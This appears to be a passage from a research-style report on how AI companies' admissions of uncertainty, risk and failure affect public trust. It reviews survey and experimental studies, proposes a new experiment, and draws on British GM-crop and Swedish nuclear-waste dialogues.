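Many of the admissions AI companies make are about what they do not know, as when Clark said that the industry does not fully understand its own systems. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested how such admissions affect trust in official statistics in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*.

In one experiment, 1,122 people each read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One group read only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read the figure and a statement that there was some uncertainty and it could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the figure was 4.52 in the first group, 4.31 in the second and 3.51 in the third. Only the third group's drop was statistically significant.

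The researchers ran three more online experiments, for 4,249 participants in all, and pooled the results. The table gives the change in standard deviations compared with people who read no admission of uncertainty:

| | Numerical range | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

People trusted a figure less when they learned that it was uncertain, which is reasonable, but their trust in the officials who told them so hardly fell, since the −0.03 is indistinguishable from zero. Vague words lowered trust in both the figure and the officials more than a range did. The researchers suspect that a range is precise enough to keep the admission of uncertainty from looking like incompetence.

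They then repeated the test on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Readers saw one of three versions of an article on British unemployment, and 1,531 answered a short survey. The version with a range gave the rate as 3.9 percent, between 3.7 and 4.1. Its readers noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist as much as other readers did. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found similar results when they tested Covid-19 statistics with 10,519 people. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in the source.

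Doubling the width of the range made no clear difference to trust, probably because readers had no way to know whether a range was wide. Readers barely noticed the word "estimated" on its own, and a chatbot's standing notice that it can make mistakes may likewise go unnoticed and have little effect. In the experiment on migration figures, people hostile to immigration trusted the figures and the officials less than others did, but they reacted to the admission of uncertainty in the same way.

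However, averages can hide opposite reactions, because the same admission can please one listener and alarm another. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes early studies in which officials discussed a range of estimates for an environmental health risk. In one, most people took this as a sign of honesty. In a similar follow-up, equal numbers agreed and disagreed that the government seemed honest, and about a third thought it less competent. A later analysis across several studies found that 25 to 49 percent of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 percent took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. These findings fit Mayer and colleagues' distinction between integrity and ability.

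These results don't necessarily apply to predictions of disaster. Van der Bles and colleagues studied gaps in knowledge about the present, such as how many people are out of work now. They distinguish these from uncertainty about the future, where earlier research finds that people generally dislike ambiguity. Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" is not based on counting and has no margin of error. A company that published how often its model broke rules in tests, with a range, would be much closer to what these researchers tested.

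### Bad news and good news

Some psychologists think that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which would make candor about failure damaging. Paul Slovic, an American psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, called this the asymmetry principle. Slovic (1993), *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, reports a study in which 103 college students rated how much each of 45 imaginary news items would change their trust in the managers of a nearby nuclear power plant. Bad news, such as officials covering up a potential safety problem, had far more effect than good news, such as a year without safety problems.

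Slovic gave several reasons why trust is easier to lose than to gain. Bad events tend to be specific and visible, like an accident or a lie, while good management mostly means that nothing goes wrong. People also give bad events more weight and tend to find bad news more credible than good. Distrust then reinforces itself, because people who distrust an organization avoid contact with it and assume the worst about its later actions. On this account, even years of good behavior alone wouldn't restore trust.

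The only good news in Slovic's list that substantially raised trust was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down. Trust rose most when the managers gave up some control, which is the kind of vulnerability O'Neill recommends. A company that held monthly public meetings but kept every decision to itself would not be making itself vulnerable in this way.

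Later researchers confirmed the asymmetry but found limits to it. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and again found that negative events affected trust more than positive ones. They also examined whether prior beliefs could explain part of this, since people who already dislike a technology may find bad news about it more convincing. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys on nuclear power and food in which both people's initial trust and whether the news was good or bad mattered. Existing trust can survive bad news, but AI companies have little of it, especially those that most people have no opinion about.

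Participants in all these studies predicted their own reactions to hypothetical events. People who imagine a cover-up may overestimate how long they would care about it.

Disclosing a failure gives the public bad news about the failure and good news about the company's honesty, so the asymmetry principle predicts a net loss of trust. That loss is a reason for silence only if nobody else would have revealed the failure. Otherwise, the company should compare the trust it would lose by disclosing the failure with the larger loss if it were caught. An online trial on Covid-19 vaccines gives some support for this. Conflicting information that appeared later reduced trust and willingness to vaccinate among people who had first heard confident claims, but an early admission of uncertainty protected against the loss.

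### Warnings about AI and concern

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested how headlines about AI affect people's worries. In three online experiments, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain headlines that depicted AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms (such as bias and misinformation), or emphasized its benefits. According to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms. In every case, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

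The experiments are good evidence against one of Kayser-Bril's suspicions, that talk of extinction distracts from present harm, at least among the public. They also support part of Ng's argument, because they show that warnings of catastrophe make people more afraid of it. They don't support the rest of that argument, because Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, not trust. The headlines also didn't come from an AI company warning about its own product, and reading a few of them in a survey is weak exposure compared with years of interviews and podcasts.

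A public event exposes people to more candor about risk but makes for a much weaker study. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who came to hear Nate Soares at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, then took questions and counterarguments from the moderator, Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, followed by questions from the audience.

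Eighty-nine of about 180 attendees answered the survey both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate. None of the 10 self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs.

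The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the talk and how much from answering the same question twice in a room full of worried people. The audience had chosen to attend an event about human extinction, and its initial estimate was ten times the 5 percent median in a 2023 sample of AI researchers. The speaker and the moderator wrote the study. Its most plausible finding is that newcomers changed their estimates more than people who had already heard the arguments. That would help Ng's side explain why concern about AI jumped in 2023 and then leveled off. The survey measured concern but not the audience's opinion of Soares.

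### Acceptance and trust in the technology

Warnings about jobs can reduce people's willingness to use AI, and the best evidence comes from an experiment on managers. In November 2025, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues recruited about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain for *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (2025) and randomly assigned each to watch one of three videos about two minutes long. One summarized research on AI's effect on productivity, one summarized research on how AI may displace workers, and one gave generic facts about AI companies. Afterward the managers rated their plans to adopt AI, to argue for it at work and to hire or dismiss staff.

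The video on displacement lowered managers' intention to adopt AI or argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two-thirds of those who saw it scored below the comparison group's average. It also lowered their staffing plans by 0.2 standard deviations, so the managers became more cautious about both AI and staffing rather than planning to replace people with machines. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, though it made managers with little experience of AI more willing to argue for it.

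This looks like Slovic's asymmetry again, with acceptance in place of trust. The researchers favor the explanation that only the bad news was new to these managers, since more than 70 percent already felt positive about AI and only 13 percent expected it mainly to displace labor. The good news might have moved more people in a group of pessimists.

The effect is strikingly large for managers who used AI, liked it and stood to gain from it. Two minutes of evidence made them hesitate, and Amodei and Suleyman's forecasts about office jobs may well have had the same effect on some of their companies' customers. But the managers reported their intentions right after watching the video, and a manager whose boss wants AI in every department by spring may not be able to act on such doubts. The video also presented research rather than a company's opinion, so the experiment can't show whether managers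 would have punished a company for telling them the same thing.

Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) studied trust in the technology itself in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, a title that slightly overstates what their design can show. They surveyed 1,491 American adults from a nationally representative panel in March and April 2024. Half read three short news excerpts about AI, one each on language, medicine and romantic relationships. The other half read three excerpts about non-AI scientific advances in the same areas. Everyone then rated on a five-point scale whether they trusted the advance based on the information in the text.

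| Area | AI excerpt | Excerpt on other science | Difference in trust (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | The models behind ChatGPT | How babies learn language through rhythm | −0.75 |
| Medicine | Software that detects cervical cancer in images | An experimental treatment for ovarian cancer | −0.23 |
| Relationships | Chatbot companions | Brain chemistry and romantic love | −1.22 |

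People trusted AI less than other science in all three areas. But everyone in the experiment read an excerpt, so it cannot show that learning about AI lowered trust from its earlier level. Both groups might have gained trust, with the AI group gaining less. The excerpts also differed in ways besides whether they were about AI. For example, trusting an account of how babies learn to talk means believing a finding, while trusting a chatbot companion may mean imagining being in love with one. The medical pair is the fairest comparison, because both texts are about cancer and describe a potential benefit to patients, and it produced by far the smallest gap.

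Nikolova and Angrisani also asked about fear, excitement, understanding and benefit to humanity, and estimated how much of the gap each could account for. For language, the main factor was fear. For medicine, it was that AI excited people less, and for relationships, that people saw less benefit to humanity. Understanding was a minor factor everywhere and accounted for almost none of the gap in medicine. In *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, a summary for Brookings, they add that the results did not depend on what people already knew about AI or science, which is further evidence against the deficit model.

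The finding on fear suggests that candid warnings could lower trust in a technology by making people more afraid of it, even while raising trust in the speaker. But the evidence that fear lowers trust is correlational, because people rated both after reading the same text. People who distrust chatbots for other reasons may report more fear of them.

### Trust in AI companies

Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, came closer to testing the case for dialogue. In a vignette experiment in February 2024, they asked 600 people in Singapore to grade imaginary AI companies. Five statements described each company, and each statement had a good, a middling and a poor version, which made 243 possible companies. Each participant graded 40 of them. The researchers discarded each participant's first 13 grades as practice and analyzed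 the other 27, or 16,200 grades in all.

A company with the poor version of every statement got an estimated grade of 2.9. The table shows how much a better version of each statement added, with the others held constant:

| Statement | Middling version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how its AI works | Selectively: +0.87 | Fully: +1.82 |
| Regard for society | Envisions benefits, ignores customers' feedback: +0.69 | Envisions benefits, heeds feedback: +1.52 |
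| Standards it follows | National: +0.47 | International: +0.62 |
| Training data | Much public data: +0.43 | A little purpose-made data: +0.02 |
| Situations its AI can handle | Some complex ones: +0.12 | Many complex ones: +0.14 |

The second row isolates the effect of listening. The middling and good versions differ only in whether the company takes customers' feedback into account, so listening added 1.52 − 0.69, or about 0.83 points, a little less than half of what a full explanation added. A company that both explained and listened gained more than the sum of the separate effects. Of all these experiments, this one is the most encouraging for Clark and others who think explaining and listening can win trust.

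These results are less encouraging than they look. Participants learned as a fact that a company heeded feedback, but a real company has to persuade people that it does, and few Americans call AI leaders credible. The grades therefore measure how much a company gains by listening when nobody doubts that it listens. People who grade 40 short lists in a row can also tell which items are supposed to be good, which makes the differences larger than if each person judged one company. The sample came from Telegram groups that recruit people for experiments in Singapore, and more than a quarter of participants had no job.

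Reliability hardly mattered in this experiment, but that doesn't suggest that a company can admit weaknesses without losing trust. Even the least reliable company could handle ordinary tasks, and none of the companies had failed at anything. No statement mentioned a danger, and the good version of the statement on society described benefits the company envisioned.

Outside standards added only about a third as much as a full explanation did. This is surprising given American polls, in which people prefer independent tests and legal liability to company statements. One reason may be that the vignettes mentioned standards but not enforcement. Singaporeans and Americans may also differ in how much they expect of a company that nobody is checking.

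Research on people who use AI, as opposed to companies that make it, is less encouraging about disclosure. In thirteen experiments published in 2025, the management researchers Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trusted professors, managers, investment funds and others less when they disclosed using AI in their work than when they said nothing. The loss of trust was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology, and it occurred whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI.

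These experiments are an awkward comparison for AI companies, because a professor who admits to having a machine grade essays is confessing to a shortcut, whereas everybody knows that OpenAI uses AI. But the results are what the asymmetry principle would predict for an embarrassing fact. Silence is best for the speaker if the fact never comes out, and confessing is better than being exposed if it does. An honest company therefore has no advantage over a secretive one until somebody checks, so whether candor helps may depend on whether journalists, regulators and whistleblowers can find out what companies hide.

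### A real incident and executives' warnings

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the only test here that used warnings from named AI executives. The memo comes from Engagious, a research firm that tests political messages. Participants in its focus groups turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they listened to it. Engagious held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, once in late July 2026 and again in August.

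In July the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found the argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. After more details emerged about the Hugging Face attack in the following weeks, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the attack and reported "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to conservatives as well.

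Engagious does not name its client in the memo. The client probably favored regulation, because the memo includes a script arguing for "safety guardrails", including federal testing of AI systems and a way to switch them off in a crisis, and describes the opposing arguments as "weak". Engagious reports neither the number of participants nor any scores.

The comparison between the two rounds also can't isolate the effect of the Hugging Face incident. The August script had other changes, including an acknowledgment that AI risk sounds like Hollywood and a new argument that AI is dehumanizing. The rounds also took place on different dates, and Engagious did not randomly assign participants to hear about executives or about the incident.

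Even so, the result is plausible, because the incident was easier to check than a forecast and had a victim. It also complicates Sacks's complaint that executives were scaring the public. If these conservatives are typical, the warnings mostly failed to scare people. The result doesn't settle whether the warnings reduced trust in the executives, because Engagious was testing how to persuade people of a danger. A listener could find the Hugging Face story alarming and think less of OpenAI for the hack, more of it for admitting it, or both.

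Engagious also tested a script of optimistic claims about AI. Participants did not believe many of its promises about health, long life, food and the economy, which is what Amodei said would happen to a cheerful marketing campaign.

### Testing a company's own candor

The table below compares the main experiments. A blank means the researchers did not report that outcome. Numbers are in standard deviations except in the last row.

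| Experiment | What people saw | Concern | Acceptance | Trust in the technology or figure | Trust in the speaker or company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petersen and colleagues | Open account of a vaccine's drawbacks | | Fell | | Rose |
| University of Erfurt | CDC's unfounded doubt about vaccines | | Fell | | Fell |
| van der Bles and colleagues | Uncertainty as a range | | | −0.15 | No clear change |
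| van der Bles and colleagues | Uncertainty in words | | | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| Neuroscience News | Headlines about AI catastrophe | Rose | | | |
| Merritt and colleagues | Video on job displacement | Rose | −0.4 to −0.5 | | |
| Nikolova and Angrisani | News about AI instead of other science | | | −0.23 to −1.22 | |
| Prissé and colleagues | Company that explains its AI fully | | | | +1.82 points |

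None of these experiments tested how an AI company's admissions about its own technology affect trust in that company. The experiments on AI mostly measured concern, acceptance or trust in the technology. In the one that measured trust in companies, participants learned how open each company was, but no company admitted to anything. The evidence that honesty about drawbacks raises trust in the speaker is about health authorities.

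Researchers could fill the gap with methods they already use. They would randomly assign adults to read one of seven short texts about the same AI company, using its real statements wherever possible:

1. Neutral facts about its history and products.
2. A general assurance that it takes safety seriously.
3. A risk warning in words, like Clark's statement that he is deeply afraid.
4. The same warning with a probability attached.
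5. The company's own disclosure of a failure, such as OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack.
6. The same failure as a journalist's discovery.
7. The company's disclosure, plus something it gave up as a result, such as a pause in training.

Comparing texts 2 and 3 would test Amodei's claim about honesty, and comparing 1 and 3 would test Ng's belief that warnings do damage. Comparing 5 and 6 would measure what a company gains by confessing before somebody else finds out. Comparing 5 and 7 would show whether people reward a sacrifice more than words, as O'Neill's sock shop example suggests.

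Effects on trust in a speaker tend to be small, so the groups would have to be large. An experiment comparing two groups needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5 percent significance threshold.

- For d = 0.2, roughly the cost of admitting uncertainty in words: 15.68 / 0.04 = 392 people per group, or 2,744 in all
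- For d = 0.1: 15.68 / 0.01 = 1,568 people per group, or 10,976 in all

The larger figure is close to the number of people Hoes and Gilardi surveyed, so the study is affordable. Amodei's claim that honesty is "no worse" needs a slightly different test, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. The researchers would have to choose in advance the largest loss of trust they would still count as "no worse", say 0.1 standard deviations, and then show that the true loss is very probably smaller.

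Experiments on candor about risk would measure concern, acceptance, trust in the technology and trust in the company separately. Questions about the company should cover its competence, its honesty and its regard for the public's interests individually. The experiments could also measure behavior, for example by letting participants choose at the end whether the company may keep their answers to train its models. Agreeing would be a small sign of trust that requires giving something up.

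Two additions would make the experiment more realistic. Half of each group could also read a critic's reply that the company is using fear as marketing, since such replies usually appear within hours of a public warning. The researchers should also repeat the questions a month later, because a warning may still worry people after they have forgotten how honest the speaker seemed. A company could pay for the study, but outsiders would have to run it and commit beforehand to publishing the results, because an AI company would have a strong incentive to hide a finding that its warnings had reduced public trust in it.

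## What earlier public dialogues on contested technologies achieved

Experiments can show how a statement affects readers within a few minutes, but dialogue takes months or years. The best evidence on its effects comes from governments and companies that held dialogues about other technologies, such as genetically modified (GM) food and the burial of nuclear waste.

### Britain's turn to dialogue

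In the early 1990s British ministers assured the public that beef was safe, although cattle were dying of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably spread to people.

A committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of Parliament, then investigated the public's relationship with science. Lord Jenkin, who led the inquiry, described its background at a meeting summarized by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2000). Besides BSE, he mentioned the disputes over GM crops and the Brent Spar, an oil storage buoy that Shell wanted to sink in the Atlantic until a Greenpeace campaign stopped it.

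The House of Lords committee's report, *Science and Society* (2000), diagnosed a "crisis of trust" and called for dialogue in place of one-way education. It warned that "excluding moral, social, ethical and other concerns" from a decision invites hostility (quoted in edie's *House of Lords committee says scientists need to rebuild public's trust*). According to *A brief history of science and society*, a Greenpeace document, the report also set the conditions that organizers should act in good faith and make the dialogue's role in policy clear from the start. A year later, Jenkin told the Lords that few committee reports could have met with such enthusiasm, including from the government (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 2001).

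### How "GM Nation?" worked

The government had an early chance to act on that enthusiasm with GM food. Shops had withdrawn a GM tomato paste, and protesters were destroying crops in official field trials. In 2001 the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, an advisory body that included people with opposing views, recommended a wide public debate before ministers decided whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. The government agreed, and commissioned a review of the science and a study of costs and benefits to run alongside the debate.

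Ministers first offered £250,000 for the debate. Hagan's *Public debate or PR stunt?* reports that the commission's members called this "derisory" and warned that the exercise might look like public relations. After more pressure, the government doubled the budget and allowed more time. Michael Meacher, environment minister until June 2003, later told the Open University that the government "didn't actually want too many people getting into this debate".

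An independent steering board, with members from across the range of opinion on GM farming, oversaw the debate, and a government communications agency did most of the daily work. The main phase, called "GM Nation?", lasted from June 3 to July 18, 2003. The table follows Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*:

| Part of the debate | Size | Who took part |
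|---|---|---|
| Preliminary workshops | 9 workshops of 16 to 20 people | Ordinary citizens in eight, people active on the issue in one |
| National meetings | 6, with about 1,000 people in all | Anyone |
| Regional meetings | About 40 | Anyone |
| Local meetings | More than 600 (an estimate) | Anyone |
| Website | More than 24,000 visitors | Anyone |
| Feedback forms | 36,553 | Anyone |
| "Narrow-but-deep" groups | 10 groups, 77 people in all | Recruited citizens with little involvement in the issue |

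The workshops came first, in November 2002, so that ordinary people's questions could shape the debate. The organizers estimated that about 20,000 people attended the meetings, but they did not know about many of the local ones. At one stage the best list of local meetings was on the website of a group campaigning against GM food.

Just over half of those who returned forms wanted no GM crops in Britain under any circumstances. Just Food reported that 86 percent did not want to eat GM food, and that many participants thought the government had already made up its mind. The GM companies' trade association replied that "public meetings do not equal public opinion" and claimed that campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80 percent of the forms. Malcolm Grant, the law professor who chaired the debate, rejected that (McCarthy).

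### What people thought after learning more

The organizers had foreseen the problem of self-selection and set up the narrow-but-deep groups as a check on it. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. Between meetings, members read the official material and anything else they could find, and kept diaries of what they learned and whom they talked to. They filled in the feedback form at the start and again at the second meeting.

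The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* describes how their views changed. They began with more doubts and fewer fixed positions than the people at the open meetings. After two weeks they were more convinced that GM technology could bring some benefits, especially in medicine, but also more worried about its risks and deeply uncertain about its long-term effect on health. They wanted to delay GM crops, whereas many people at the open meetings wanted to abandon them.

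This was a direct test of the deficit model, the idea that information cures distrust, and the results went against it. But the test was small, and even a random sample of 77 people has a margin of error of about 11 points. The test had no comparison group, and members chose much of their own reading in a summer when newspapers were full of GM stories. The steering board also used the groups to argue that the wider public was not so different from the activists. The researchers Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend objected in *Nature*, and the organizers later put less weight on the claim.

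The official evaluators, a team of academics whom the board did not pay, ran a better check. They commissioned the polling firm MORI, now part of Ipsos, to interview a representative sample of 1,363 people at home between July and September 2003. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that only 36 percent opposed GM food, while 13 percent supported it and 39 percent did neither. The forms had therefore exaggerated outright hostility, but they correctly showed that few people were enthusiastic.

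### The evaluation

The evaluators judged the debate against the board's own aims, the criteria that participants seemed to use, and standards from earlier research. They watched all six national meetings, collected questionnaires and interviewed board members. In their main account, Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues called the debate innovative but found important flaws.

People enjoyed the national meetings and mostly thought the organizers fair and competent. But the participants were unrepresentative, and some complained that nobody had come to argue for GM crops. Money was short, and the board had only ten weeks after the last meeting to report. The evaluators called its analysis "over-hasty, under-resourced and methodologically worrying". A committee of MPs called the debate "an opportunity missed", according to GMWatch's *Government face GM debate criticism* (2003).

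Rowe and colleagues judged that the debate had a minor influence on policy, as many participants had predicted. Nick Pidgeon, one of the evaluators, reported in *Perceptions and Public Policy* (2004) that 77 percent of respondents to the MORI survey still thought debates of this kind would be very or fairly useful for other new technologies.

### Trust before and after

MORI had put some of the same questions to 296 people in July 2002, before the debate, which allows a rough comparison of trust in the government as a regulator of GM food:

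| | July 2002 | July–September 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident that the government regulates GM food adequately | 20% | 19% |
| Not confident | 41% | 55% |
| Want regulators separate from government | 59% | 79% |
| Want regulators separate from industry | 65% | 80% |
| Would like a personal say in decisions | 27% | 45% |

The share who lacked confidence rose by more than sampling error, which would be about 9 points with a design effect of 2. So the debate did not restore trust in the government on this issue, and more people distrusted the government at the end than before.

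That doesn't prove the debate caused the damage. If 20,000 people went to the meetings, a sample of 1,363 would on average contain fewer than one of them, so almost everyone MORI interviewed had at most read or heard about the debate. The government was also in trouble over its case for the Iraq war. David Kelly, a weapons expert at the center of that scandal, died two days before the interviews began.

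Opposition to GM food fell in the same year. MORI found 56 percent opposed in February 2003, 46 percent during the debate in June and 36 percent afterward. Support stayed at 13 or 14 percent, so people had moved from opposition to neutrality or indecision. The 36 percent figure came from a longer questionnaire about several risks, which may have made GM food seem less worrying by comparison. But if the trend is real, the public was becoming less hostile to the technology while losing confidence in its regulators, and polling on acceptance alone would have suggested a success.

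### What the government decided

Margaret Beckett, the minister responsible, had promised to listen. On March 9, 2004, she told the House of Commons that Britain would oppose growing the GM beet and oilseed rape it had tested commercially, but would accept one GM maize in principle, subject to conditions (Hansard (2004)). These decisions followed field trials that compared the effects of GM and conventional crops on wildlife. She acknowledged that the public was uneasy and that, as people learned more, "their hostility deepened".

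John Whittingdale, for the opposition, claimed the debate had shown that 90 percent of the public opposed commercial growing, and asked what its point was if ministers ignored the result. Beckett answered that the commission had never meant it as a referendum, only as a way to explore the public's concerns and questions. She had the stronger argument about the numbers, since Whittingdale was treating self-selected participants as the whole country. But the misunderstanding was largely the government's fault, because it had not explained beforehand how much weight the public's views would have relative to the science and the economics. The House of Lords committee had asked organizers to do this.

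Beckett announced some measures that people had asked for, including labels and rules to keep GM and conventional crops apart. It is hard to tell whether she would have done so without the debate. Soon afterward the company that made the maize withdrew it, leaving Britain with no GM crop ready to plant. Many participants thus got the outcome they wanted, but they had no reason to credit the debate for it.

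### A dialogue with a veto in Sweden

Around 1980, SKB, a company owned by Sweden's nuclear power industry, started test drilling to find a place to bury spent nuclear fuel, and protesters blocked it at several sites. On Kynnefjäll, an upland near the Norwegian border, residents kept watch around the clock for almost twenty years.

In 1992 SKB, Sweden's nuclear waste company, wrote to every municipality in the country asking for permission to study its suitability for a spent fuel repository. Two small municipalities in the north, Storuman and Malå, agreed. After the studies, each held a referendum on whether to continue. SKB left both after 71 percent voted no in Storuman in 1995 and 54 percent voted no in Malå in 1997.

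The remaining candidates had real power, because Swedish law lets the government override a municipality's veto on such a facility only in narrow circumstances. A fund financed by a charge on nuclear electricity paid for municipalities to inform residents and hire their own experts. In 2001 and 2002 the councils of Östhammar and Oskarshamn, which already had nuclear power plants, voted by large majorities to let SKB drill. Tierp's council narrowly refused, and SKB left there too.

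SKB chose a site at Forsmark, in Östhammar, in 2009. In 2018 an environmental court advised the government that SKB had not yet shown that its copper canisters would resist corrosion for long enough, and Östhammar called off a referendum it had planned for that spring. SKB supplied more evidence. The council voted 38 to 7 in favour of the repository in October 2020, and the government approved it in January 2022. Polls that SKB commissioned in the municipality have generally put support at around three-quarters or more.

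SKB is a closer model for an AI company than the British government is, because it had a well-known commercial interest in the outcome. It still won consent, after two other towns had refused and it had withdrawn from both. Those withdrawals worked like the returns policy in O'Neill's sock shop example. Residents of Östhammar did not have to rely on SKB's assurance that their town could refuse, because they had seen it accept refusals elsewhere.

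However, consent does not necessarily indicate trust. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg surveyed four of the municipalities during their discussions and found that people's views of a repository correlated with their attitude to nuclear power and how risky they thought the repository was, as well as with their trust. People whose neighbors worked at the power plant may already have been inclined to accept a repository.

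Money may have mattered too. In 2009 SKB's owners promised the two finalists up to 2 billion kronor of local investment, with three-quarters going to the municipality that did not get the repository. That split was a poor incentive to host the repository, but it gave both towns a reason to stay in the process.

### Wynne's objection

Restoring trust was one of the main hopes behind Britain's turn to dialogue. In 2006 Wynne argued that the hope itself was a mistake.

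Wynne disputes the usual story that the British trusted science until BSE. He calls it a "creation myth", because people had been fighting official experts over nuclear power and pesticides for decades. He also thinks institutions had been asking for more and more trust, by justifying ever more decisions in the name of science.

Wynne accepts that the public knows little science, but he argues that ignorance does not explain the opposition and that institutions replaced this bad explanation with others like it. They came to think that people lacked trust, did not know the benefits, or failed to grasp that science is uncertain. Robert May, a former chief scientific adviser to the government, complained in 2000 that the public mistakenly expected life could be free of risk. Wynne calls this a largely evidence-free assertion. In the interviews and discussion groups he cites, people took uncertainty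 for granted and doubted the experts for claiming too much control.

According to that research, people worried most about effects nobody had predicted, and usually did not conclude that the technology should stop. They wanted the authorities to admit that surprises were possible, to have a plan for them with someone accountable, and to allow discussion of whose interests were driving the technology. A risk assessment does none of this because it covers only the harms experts have thought of, and authorities who repeat it imply that people's concern does not count.

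"GM Nation?" fits much of this account. In the MORI survey, 85 percent thought too little was known about GM food's long-term effects on health, and the narrow-but-deep groups grew more uncertain about those effects. Beckett told Parliament that reviewers had found no verifiable ill effects in seven years of people eating GM products. That may well be true, but it is little evidence about the long term. Her promise of continued monitoring and her proposal that the GM industry compensate farmers who lost money were closer to what Wynne's subjects wanted.

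Wynne's most radical claim is that using a relationship of trust as an instrument is a "contradiction in terms", because someone who listens in order to change the other person's response is trying to manage that person. Like O'Neill, he concludes that an organization can control only its own trustworthiness. He found the same wish to manage people's responses in a 2004 British government plan, which promised early public debate partly because technologies "may be held back by public scepticism".

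### The practitioners' replies

The best reply to Wynne is that most of this is right but does not count against engagement. Building trust was only one of five reasons Pidgeon listed for dialogue. The others were to bring public values into decisions, improve those decisions, resolve conflict and inform people. An organizer who gets a better decision has not wasted the money, even if polls show no change in trust. The physicist Richard Jones, writing about nanotechnology in *The Stalinists of public engagement* on his blog Soft Machines, similarly saw a key role for engagement in informing choices about which research to pursue.

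Practitioners also concluded that "GM Nation?" had come too late, when the crops already existed and people could only accept or reject them. They proposed "upstream" engagement, which begins before a technology has important uses. Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering tried this with workshops on nanotechnology in December 2003, a month before a survey in which only 19 percent of people could define the word. Starting earlier gave participants more room to influence the technology. They were enthusiastic about its possible benefits, but they were already asking who could be trusted to control it.

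The argument about motive is weaker than it sounds, since people often listen partly because they want something, as a doctor does who hopes the patient will take the medicine. Wynne himself concedes that wanting a result is not the problem, and objects instead to imposing it on the other side while pretending to listen. SKB wanted a burial site throughout, but the towns' veto kept it from imposing one. The Swedish case suggests that an organization with a selfish aim can hold an honest dialogue if the other side can say no.

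Part of Wynne's objection applies even there. Östhammar's council could accept or refuse a repository, but it did not decide how much nuclear waste Sweden would go on producing. Swedes had voted on the future of nuclear power in 1980, but few technologies are put to a national vote.

### When dialogue changes trust

The power to refuse seems to matter most. "GM Nation?" reached far more people than Storuman's referendum, but the government kept control of every decision, and many participants expected it to ignore them. That fits Slovic's finding about a local board with the authority to close a nuclear plant. When participants have no veto, organizers can still say beforehand what the results may change and explain afterward how they used them.

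Time and independent advice probably matter too. Östhammar's council spent two decades on its decision, had money to pay for its own scrutiny, and paused when a court found a gap in the evidence. The British debate lasted six weeks. Participants in its narrow-but-deep groups studied GM crops for two weeks and became more discerning about them, but not more favorable. An organization should therefore expect an honest dialogue to strengthen some objections.

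Trust also spreads poorly beyond the people involved. A town council can speak for a town because its residents elected it and can ask it questions, but nobody elected the 77 people in the narrow-but-deep groups, and few other citizens knew about them. This limits what AI companies can learn from Sweden, because no council speaks for everyone a chatbot affects. It is fairly clear whose consent a company needs for a data center, since a data center has neighbors.

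These cases cannot prove that dialogue caused any change in trust. SKB, the Swedish nuclear waste company, found willing towns by asking for volunteers, so the towns with the most to fear or the least to gain could stay out. In Canada, one organization used the same process in several communities. In 2024, 77 percent of voters in Ignace, Ontario, supported hosting a nuclear waste repository, compared with 51 percent in South Bruce, in the same province. Because the process was the same, much of the difference must come from the communities themselves.

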